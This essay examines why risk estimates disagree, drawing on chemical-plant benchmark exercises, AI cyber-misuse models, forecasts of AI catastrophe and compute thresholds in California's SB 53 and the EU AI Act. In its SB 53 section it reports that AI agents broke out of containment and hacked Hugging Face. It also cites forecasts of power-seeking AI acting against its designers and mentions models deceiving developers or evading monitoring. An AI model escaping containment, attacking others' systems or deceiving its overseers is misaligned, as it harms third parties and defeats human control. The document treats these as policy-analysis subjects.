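The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed much more on which accidents were more likely than on how likely they were. In the recalculated figures, all six ranked the rupture or disconnection of the ship unloading arm as most likely, and four ranked the rupture of the truck's tank as least likely. A team that is pessimistic about everything will overestimate the frequencies but may still rank the accidents correctly. These results therefore support using risk models to decide which safeguards to buy first more than using them to check whether a plant's risk is below a fixed limit.

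The deterministic team ranked the accidents in nearly the opposite order. It rated the rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely and the failure of the ship unloading arm among the least likely. Counting the failures an accident requires is misleading if some are common and others extremely rare. Teams can agree on a ranking because they share a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six fully independent opinions would be.

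### What the spread did to planning decisions

Planners use risk analyses to decide what people may build near a hazardous plant. Under the French approach at the time, they drew a zone around the plant based on how far the effects of an accident would reach. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team's result implied a zone with a radius of 570 metres (about one square kilometre), while another's implied a radius of 3,800 metres (about 45 square kilometres).

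The Dutch approach also took account of probability, using the annual chance that an accident at the plant would kill someone who stayed in one place all year. The limit for a new plant was one in a million, and the teams' estimates of the average distance at which the risk fell to that level ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. For an existing plant, the limit was one in 100,000 and the estimates ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. The twofold difference for a new plant is small compared with the differences for single scenarios, but it could still decide whether a housing estate 1,200 metres away was acceptable. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the choice of team could matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

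The teams' differences did not affect one decision. Dutch rules also limited how many people an accident could kill, with a lower limit for more frequent accidents. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit was ten people. The teams' estimates at that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000, so every team found the plant unacceptable. However, the organisers had placed an unrealistically large population near the plant to make differences easier to see, which raised all the estimates. With fewer people nearby, some teams might have approved the plant and others rejected it.

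### Exercises that fixed more of the scenario

A later European exercise did the same with an imaginary hydrogen filling station. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling Station* (Ham, Marangon and colleagues), nine organisations first assessed the station in their usual way. Two of them used a risk matrix, a grid that sorts scenarios by likelihood and severity. One put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone, while the other put all of its own in the green zone and concluded that the station needed no further safety measures. They had divided the axes of their grids differently, so the colours meant different things. The first stage produced so many incompatible results that the organisers added a second.

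For this second stage, the organisers specified the size, location and pressure of four leaks, and six organisations estimated only the consequences. In one scenario, hydrogen escaped through an 8 mm hole inside the compressor building. Estimates of the leak rate were fairly close, from 0.83 to 1.37 kg a second, but estimates of the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, a factor of 60. The organisation with the lowest estimate assumed that a wall would give way early and release the pressure, while the one with the highest assumed strong walls. The organisers had specified the room's volume and ventilation, but apparently not the strength of its walls.

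In 2022 the UK Health and Safety Executive and several US bodies compared predictions with measurements from six real releases of ammonia, three in the Nevada desert in 1983 and three in Sweden in 1993 and 1994. According to *Summary of results from the Jack Rabbit III international model inter-comparison exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022), 21 groups simulated the releases using the same detailed inputs, such as the size of the opening, the release rate and the wind speed, and produced 26 sets of predictions.

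Models that track the gas as puffs or particles still gave concentrations that differed by one to two orders of magnitude. The most detailed fluid simulations agreed closely with each other. Five groups ran the same program, PHAST, but set it up differently, mainly in whether they assumed the ammonia left the opening as pure vapour or as a mixture of vapour and liquid. Some of their predictions differed from the measurements by a factor of two in the Nevada tests and a factor of ten in the Swedish ones.

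The measurements also revealed an error that a comparison between teams would have missed. A comparison exercise measures disagreement, and teams that agree can all be wrong in the same direction. At 800 metres in the first Nevada test, 14 of the 19 predictions were too low. Without the measurements, an organiser might have treated those 14 as correct and the five higher predictions as outliers.

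Shared guidelines seem to help teams reach similar results. In the Dutch study *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared five sets of tools on an imaginary plant and asked the users to follow published national guidelines. The results were largely within a factor of ten, which the report calls a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. Every participant departed from the guidelines somewhere, and the differences were larger where the method was less well established. No group worked without the guidelines, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement was due to them. Similar results can also come from different rules. When INERIS and RIVM, a French and a Dutch public institute, applied their countries' official methods to the same imaginary fuel depot, they found considerable similarity in the risk despite significant differences between the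 methods.

A regulator that reviews one finished analysis instead of commissioning several may still find that experts disagree just as much. In *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment in Central and Eastern European Countries* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007), officials and risk experts from countries that had recently joined the EU or were applying to join reviewed the same analysis of a chemical plant. Their opinions varied no less than those of teams in earlier exercises that had done their own analyses. For the worst accident, the rupture of a rail wagon full of sulphur dioxide, they tended to prefer a frequency about 100 times higher than the one in the analysis. The consultant who had supplied the original figures objected that some of the proposed replacements were unrealistic.

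The reviewers also paid little attention to the assumption that staff would react to a leak within 20 minutes. A later check showed that the final risk estimate was more sensitive to this reaction time than to other inputs. With an assumptions register that recorded how much each assumption affects the result, the reviewers would have known to examine this one.

### What carries over to frontier AI

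The pipe-length problem could easily arise in a risk model for AI. For example, in the scenario "criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital's clinical systems", one analyst might count attacks on a single hospital and another might count attacks across a country with 1,000 hospitals. Their frequency estimates could then differ a thousandfold even if they agreed about everything to do with AI. The scenario's name also doesn't specify how skilled the criminals are, how long they have, which safeguards the AI system has or how long an outage must last to count as a shutdown. A standard scenario would need to settle these points, and a trial run with several teams would be a good way to find any that its designers had missed.

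The design of ASSURANCE would also apply to frontier AI risk assessment. If teams first work freely and then repeat the calculation with some assumptions fixed, the organiser can see which assumptions caused the disagreement. It would be better to fix one assumption at a time and to withhold the teams' results from each other between rounds, so that they do not influence each other's answers.

The size of the disagreement is much less likely to carry over to frontier AI. An ammonia plant has a boundary, and its tanks and pipes stay the same while analysts study them. Lauridsen and colleagues judged that scientists understood the relevant physics well, with a few exceptions such as releases onto water. The teams could look up failure rates for pipes and tanks, and the project's scope excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. For frontier AI, human behaviour is central, there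 are no comparable tables of failure rates, and the system may change before analysts finish studying it. More of the disagreement would probably come from missing knowledge, as it did for the ship's tank, and shared definitions would not resolve it.

Agreement on a ranking of AI scenarios would be less reassuring than it was for the ammonia plant, which nobody was trying to attack. Strengthening one pipe does not make the next more likely to burst, but an attacker who finds one route blocked may try another, so the ranking could change as soon as someone acts on it. Teams assessing AI are also less likely to all find the most important hazards, because AI has had no catastrophe on which to base a checklist, whereas the ASSURANCE teams could use checklists based on past accidents.

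A well-specified AI scenario would still separate disagreements that arise because people are imagining different events from disagreements about what would happen in the same event. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk also differ by large factors, and a single probability from each forecaster cannot show which kind of disagreement is responsible.

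## Expert forecasts: how the assumed scenario changes estimates of AI risk

A small invented example shows how much an estimate of AI risk can depend on the scenario behind it.

### More attackers or better attackers

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack two companies a year. One attack in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is then:

actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success = 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1m = $10m a year

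One analyst thinks AI will mainly bring in beginners, tripling the number of groups. Another thinks it will mainly strengthen existing groups, so they attack more often, succeed more often and choose richer victims.

| | Actors | Attempts per actor | Success | Harm per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 2 | 5% | $1m | $10m |
| AI brings in beginners | 300 | 2 | 5% | $1m | $30m |
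| AI strengthens existing groups | 100 | 4 | 10% | $3m | $120m |

The analysts' totals differ by a factor of four, but they agree on the scenario without AI. They might also agree on the other two scenarios if each of them filled in the whole table.

Both effects could happen together. Calculating the two populations separately then gives $120 million plus $20 million, or $140 million. Multiplying the highest value in each column instead gives $360 million, because it treats the 200 beginners as if they had the skills of the established groups. A scenario that specifies who is attacking prevents this mistake.

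The assumed scenario also affects which safeguard is the better choice. Suppose a government can fund one of two measures at the same cost. Customer screening by AI developers would keep out 80% of the beginners but none of the established groups. Dividing company networks into sealed sections would cut the harm from each successful attack by 40%. If AI brings in beginners, screening saves $16 million a year and dividing networks saves $12 million. If AI strengthens existing groups, screening saves nothing and dividing networks saves $48 million. The government should therefore choose to divide networks unless it is more than 92% confident that AI will mainly bring in beginners. The analysts may not need to agree on which scenario is right before acting, provided they know that this is what they disagree about.

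### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

SaferAI has tried to do this calculation for real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine cyber scenarios.

They began by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The attacker types came from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. Of up to 560 possible combinations, they kept nine, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

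Each risk model has the same four factors as the example above. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK. This public catalogue groups hackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. The researchers left out any step whose failure would not stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step given that the previous step succeeded, which avoids treating the steps as independent.

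Next comes a baseline without AI, drawn from police, government and industry data. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the calculation is:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year

SaferAI published its workings, so readers can see how much each input affects the result. It estimated the harm per attack by adding $650,000 in recovery costs to $165,000 in expected ransom. For the ransom, it assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The survey it used reported an average of $106,000, which the researchers scaled up on the assumption that it was a median. If it was a mean, the expected ransom falls to about $32,000, but the harm per attack falls by only 16%. Recovery costs affect the total more, and they are volatile. Across companies of all sizes, the survey's average recovery cost fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025.

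One security expert reviewed each baseline. To test this process, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch gross errors, but they may still miss smaller ones because a reviewer who sees a finished estimate tends to stay close to it.

To add AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as a measurable stand-in for an attacker's new abilities. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures social engineering, the manipulation of people, although several of the attacks depend on it.

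SaferAI then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to link the benchmarks to the factors, and nine agreed. They imagined an AI system that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimated each factor for attackers with full access to that system. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their estimates in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and revised their answers. Ten factors and five tasks per benchmark meant 50 estimates per expert for one scenario.

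This took so much work that the human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, SaferAI prompted an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines the estimates by repeated random sampling. In each round, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of rounds, the results form a distribution of expected annual damage. Each round uses only one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about them all. Mixing experts within a round would average out their differences and make the final range too narrow.

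### What the cyber risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The researchers had chosen scenarios where they expected AI to help attackers, so this result does not show that AI increases the same share of all cyber risk. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs.

Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall probably comes from how they expressed their estimates, a problem Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very large values that raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where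 they expected little change.

No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios, and AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts or the reverse. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. In the ransomware scenarios, AI drew more groups into attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. Whether AI brings in new attackers or strengthens existing ones therefore seems to depend on the crime.

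For ransomware attacks on small companies, the simulated experts' estimates gave these figures for annual damage:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| A system that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The baseline of $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, so the closeness of the two figures does not mean that AI made no difference. The range for the October 2025 systems is also about 200-fold, even though the type of attacker, target and attack are all fixed.

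The method assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their defences in response, which raises the estimates. It also assumes that the number of attackers does not rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, which lowers the estimates, because higher profits would probably attract more criminals. The experts estimate average damage and may not allow enough for rare disasters, which would also lower the estimates. Nobody knows the net effect, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

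They also expect that such risk models will need constant updates and will eventually have to be retired, because criminals change their methods. Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for stealing and encrypting data, now increasingly just steals it. A risk model that counts an attack as successful only if it encrypts data would miss those attacks.

### A probability of crossing a threshold

SaferAI estimates an amount of damage. A regulator may instead want to know the probability that risk has passed an agreed limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating this probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a set of possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the variables that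 point to it.

An invented network with three variables shows how it works. A regulator wants the probability that annual losses from phishing will exceed a limit. This depends on whether AI can write deceptive emails as well as an expert, which has a probability of 40%, and on whether defenders adapt slowly, which has a probability of 50%. Experts supply the rest:

| Probability that losses exceed the limit | Defenders adapt slowly | Defenders adapt quickly |
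|---|---|---|
| AI writes expert-level emails | 60% | 20% |
| AI does not | 10% | 2% |

Weighting each cell by its probability gives the overall figure:

(0.4 × 0.5 × 0.60) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.20) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.10) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

New tests then show that AI does write expert-level emails. The bottom row no longer applies, and the probability rises to 40%. If the regulator requires extra safeguards above 25%, the test result triggers them. The regulator can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If losses exceed the limit and the regulator knows nothing else, the probability that defenders were slow to adapt rises from 50% to 77%.

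Jackson and colleagues start from a sample threshold that attackers would cross if AI changed their methods faster than defenders could respond, or changed the threat landscape dramatically. They divide it into areas such as finding software flaws and social engineering, and work through phishing in detail. Their variables include how believable the emails are, who sends them, how often defences detect them and how quickly defenders adapt. The evidence they collect suggests that AI can help both attackers and defenders. In one experiment, automated phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI system detected 97% of phishing emails without any false alarms, which a threshold based only on the quality of the emails would not take into account.

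An industry group recorded roughly four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the second quarter of 2020. These counts could inform a variable for attack volume, but they do not show how much of the rise AI caused.

Two teams could feed the same evidence into differently designed networks and reach different decisions. If a team leaves out how fast defenders adapt and assumes that they are slow, the invented network gives 30% instead of 20%, which is over the regulator's limit before any new test. Jackson and colleagues therefore want reviewers to check whether the network covers the whole threat, as well as whether experts find it plausible. They also recognise that society must decide what level of risk is intolerable, because statistics cannot determine it. Their paper offers a way to build thresholds rather than a definitive threshold.

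SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but in a simplified form designed to calculate the overall chance of a successful attack. This form does not support arbitrary queries, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI usually leave the scenario open. The largest structured comparison of such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its forecasts are now a historical record, since they were last updated a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. They made individual forecasts, worked in teams to improve them, and could win prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast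 better.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
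| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

How far the experts and superforecasters disagree depends on the outcome and the date. The experts' median estimate for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times for 2100. For catastrophe by 2100, it was less than six times as high.

The ranking of dangers depends on how severe an outcome is being forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A comparison of AI with other dangers therefore has to specify the level of harm.

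Published estimates from outside the tournament vary even more. Hadshar lists figures for 2120 that range from 0.0005%, by the writer James Fodor, to 10%, by the philosopher Toby Ord, a factor of 20,000. Ord's figure covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. But in the tournament's forecasts for 2100, the closest date to Ord's, widening the outcome from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity raised the medians by only four to six times. Different definitions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

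Some forecasters spell out their scenario. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 14% that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause great damage, such as losses of over $1 trillion. He multiplied four probabilities: that such capable systems become feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to build them (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40%), and that some deployed systems then do serious harm (65%). A sceptic who accepts the other three but puts the third at 4% gets 1.4%. The two can then argue about how hard it is to build safe systems, which is more productive than arguing about the totals.

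Stating a capability in advance can similarly separate the question of when AI will reach it from the question of how much risk it would add. Murray and colleagues describe work on biological attacks by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, who assume, for example, that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Halstead and Righetti then estimate how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become. People who disagree about when AI will reach that level can still compare their estimates of the added risk.

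### How much disagreement survives a shared scenario

A survey after the tournament allows a rough test. Participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Another version of the question assumed "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy grows to at least 15% above its previous peak. The figures below are medians for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts who responded.

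| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 narrowed the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk from a factor of nine to a factor of six. If nearly all the risk comes from worlds where AGI arrives by then, dividing each group's unconditional estimate by its conditional one implies a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. That difference accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the original gap, and the remaining factor of six comes from how dangerous they thought AGI would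 be. This split is approximate, because a ratio of medians need not equal the median ratio, and AGI could arrive after 2070 and still cause extinction by 2100. But it suggests that the two groups disagreed much more about how dangerous AGI would be than about how likely it was to arrive by 2070.

The time horizon made a larger difference. Given AGI by 2070, extending the period by a century tripled the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about how soon extinction would happen. The definition of advanced AI affected only the experts' estimates, which for 2100 were twice as high for AGI as for transformative AI.

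The gap in percentage points, however, widened from about 1.8 to 5 under the assumption of AGI. A policymaker comparing expected deaths would find the groups further apart than before. Whether a shared scenario reduces disagreement can therefore depend on the measure used.

The survey fixed only one condition and left open who would control the AI, how suddenly it would appear and what safeguards would exist. The tournament teams had argued about all of these. Some forecasters expected successful regulation and thought people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems, while others expected people to hand over control because it would be more efficient. A fuller scenario would settle these points and might narrow the remaining sixfold difference between the answers.

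SaferAI's study fixed much more of the scenario. Its nine human experts all considered the same kind of criminal group and company, the same baseline and the same AI ability. They still disagreed, mostly about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Their estimates of the probability of completing each step were closer, though this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

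The simulated experts' estimates show how such differences build up. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. If the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both 70% lower, their product is 9% of the original, an elevenfold difference before any disagreement about harm. For total damage, the human experts' estimates of AI's effect could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts, even though both groups had the same scenario.

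Some disagreement also reflects general expectations about the world. In the tournament, superforecasters tended to be more sceptical of both high risks and fast progress. People who generally expect societies to notice dangers and respond in time will give lower estimates for many different scenarios. An organiser could remove this effect by specifying the response, for instance that governments do nothing for a year. But forecasters would then disagree about how likely that is:

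total risk = Σ (probability of the scenario × probability of harm in that scenario)

When forecasters assume the same scenario, their estimates of the risk in that scenario can be compared. They can still disagree about how likely the scenario is, and about how much risk lies in scenarios that nobody has specified.

As in the ammonia plant example, the two groups set similar priorities for extra resources even though their risk estimates were far apart. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several catastrophic risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. They differed on how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second.

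### What elicitation cannot show

Short-range forecasts can be scored against what happens. For questions about 2050 or 2100, the tournament instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers. Better scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the experts. This would be a reason to trust the lower figures if people who are good at predicting opinions were also good at predicting events decades ahead. There is some evidence of a link for short-range forecasts but little for long-range ones. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may know each other and have discussed such questions.

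SaferAI's experts also had no data linking the hardest puzzle an AI system can solve to the number of criminals who will use it. The researchers checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average reported more uncertainty, and found that some did but others hardly did. The average itself could still be wrong. Comparing the simulated experts with the human ones has the same weakness, because it measures how well one set of guesses matches another. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less, contrary to their instructions.

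It is also unclear whether experts estimate risk more accurately in many small steps or as a total. Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step matters most, but that a list of steps leaves out some routes to harm that an expert might have considered when judging the whole. Experts may also imagine a different method at each step, so the product of their estimates may describe an attack that could not happen. An organiser could ask the same experts for both the parts and the total. A large difference would suggest that the list of steps is incomplete or that the experts had another scenario in mind for the total, although it would not show which figure is more accurate.

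## Frontier AI practice: measures kept after the evidence changed

Lawmakers cannot commission a full risk analysis of every AI model before deciding which ones to regulate, so they use a quicker measure. This is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

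The simple risk model behind a compute threshold assumes that more computation makes an AI model more capable, that more capable models are more dangerous, and that the most capable models take more than a certain number of operations to train. Anthropic has published evidence against the last assumption as it applies to California's threshold.

### Frontier AI models below California's line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer discussed how to measure AI progress (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said some of these models had advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于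 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

SB 53 counts the computation used for pretraining, in which an AI model learns to predict text. It also counts later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs to teach the model tasks such as writing code or solving problems. According to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's figure also includes the later training. Anthropic's figure is therefore comparable to the total counted under SB 53, and some AI models at the frontier are not "frontier models" under Californian law. The EU also counts computation used to generate training data, so the same AI model can have a higher total there. Any Claude model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is above the EU's threshold.

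Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single AI model above the law's compute threshold, and a large frontier developer if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Anthropic said only that "most" of its 2026 releases were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest Claude models may well be above it.

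The threshold matters more for individual AI models. SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports only for models above it, and encourages incident reports for the rest. But its whistleblower protections cover dangers from any general-purpose AI model that a frontier developer makes, so an engineer could have legal protection for reporting a danger that the company had no duty to report.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident has already become an argument for lowering SB 53's compute threshold. State officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blames the compute threshold, but the hack might not have been reportable even with a lower one, because it would still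 have had to meet the law's definition of an incident. Under that definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from one of the catastrophic risks that the law covers. An AI model deceiving its developer counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the number it takes after *t* years is:

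operations needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years after the law sets the line | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If efficiency improves by the estimated sixfold a year, the tenfold gap between the Californian and European thresholds equals about 15 months of progress. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so by December 2026 efficiency gains had offset most of that gap. A slower rate would only delay the problem, since even at threefold a year, a tenfold gain would take 25 months.

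A fixed compute threshold can also become too low. As computers get cheaper and training budgets grow, more companies will be able to use more than 10²⁵ operations to train AI models that are well behind the frontier. The threshold can therefore cover a large, harmless model and still miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

Experts had made this argument to California before it passed SB 53. Newsom had commissioned them to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the law cites. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report called static thresholds both too narrow and too broad, and proposed also considering what an AI model can do and where people use it. Soon after the law passed, in October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 had used less pretraining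 compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had continued its previous trend in compute, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations.

The legislature acknowledged one limit of its approach in SB 53's findings, which state that AI models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The findings don't mention the possibility that a model at the frontier could fall below the law's threshold.

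### The defence of compute

Compute has a practical advantage over capability because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no AI model to test. A count of operations also seems harder to dispute than a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. Supporters see compute as a first filter for choosing which AI models to examine more closely, and it need not measure risk accurately for that purpose.

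Treating compute as a first filter is a good argument for using a compute threshold, but a weaker argument for setting it at 10²⁶ operations. A first filter can let through many harmless models, because the next stage will clear them, but it must not miss the models that the next stage is meant to examine. That is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the initial duties light. SB 53's revenue test already exempts smaller companies from most of the paperwork, so a lower threshold would mainly add models from large companies.

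Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

Compute is also harder to verify than its supporters suggest. Developers usually keep their totals secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Nesov, for example, had guessed that initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Anyone using that guess would have placed those models well above California's threshold. SB 53 also counts every operation equally, whether the arithmetic is precise or rough. Computers can do rough arithmetic much faster, so two training runs with the same count may need very different amounts of hardware.

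OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly an AI model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and that none of them cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its AI systems well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data that OpenAI released but objected that loss leaves out everything an AI model learns later. OpenAI's own AI models illustrate the problem. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

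| AI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so its measure at least includes the training stage that produced much of the difference in capability.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability after training, tests of whether an AI model can evade monitoring, and AI's contribution to AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. These would reveal much more about risk than compute does, but most of the evidence arrives after training and comes from the developer. A compute threshold could still determine who must provide that evidence, if it is kept up to date.

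### Who can change the number

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the EU threshold of 10²⁵ through a delegated act, the kind of secondary legislation it used for the banking rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model does not pose one. The threshold is therefore a presumption that officials can correct case by case.

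California can change its legal definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer only by passing a new law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The department has invited public comment on all three.

Earlier proposals would have given officials more power to update thresholds and definitions. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to the California State Assembly. By September, legislators had removed this power and excluded AI models below the compute threshold altogether. The Assembly's analysis lists both among the changes made to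 address opponents' concerns.

The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two criteria favour compute over capability tests. The department may therefore find it easier to recommend a new compute threshold than a different measure, but the new threshold would soon be out of date too. If the department recommends a threshold in January 2027 and the legislature puts it into force a year later, it will already be about six times too high at Ho and colleagues' rate.

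A legislature could reduce this delay by writing annual adjustments into the law. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation, and a law could similarly lower its compute threshold each year using an official estimate of efficiency gains. The estimate would be uncertain, but keeping the threshold fixed amounts to assuming that efficiency does not improve.

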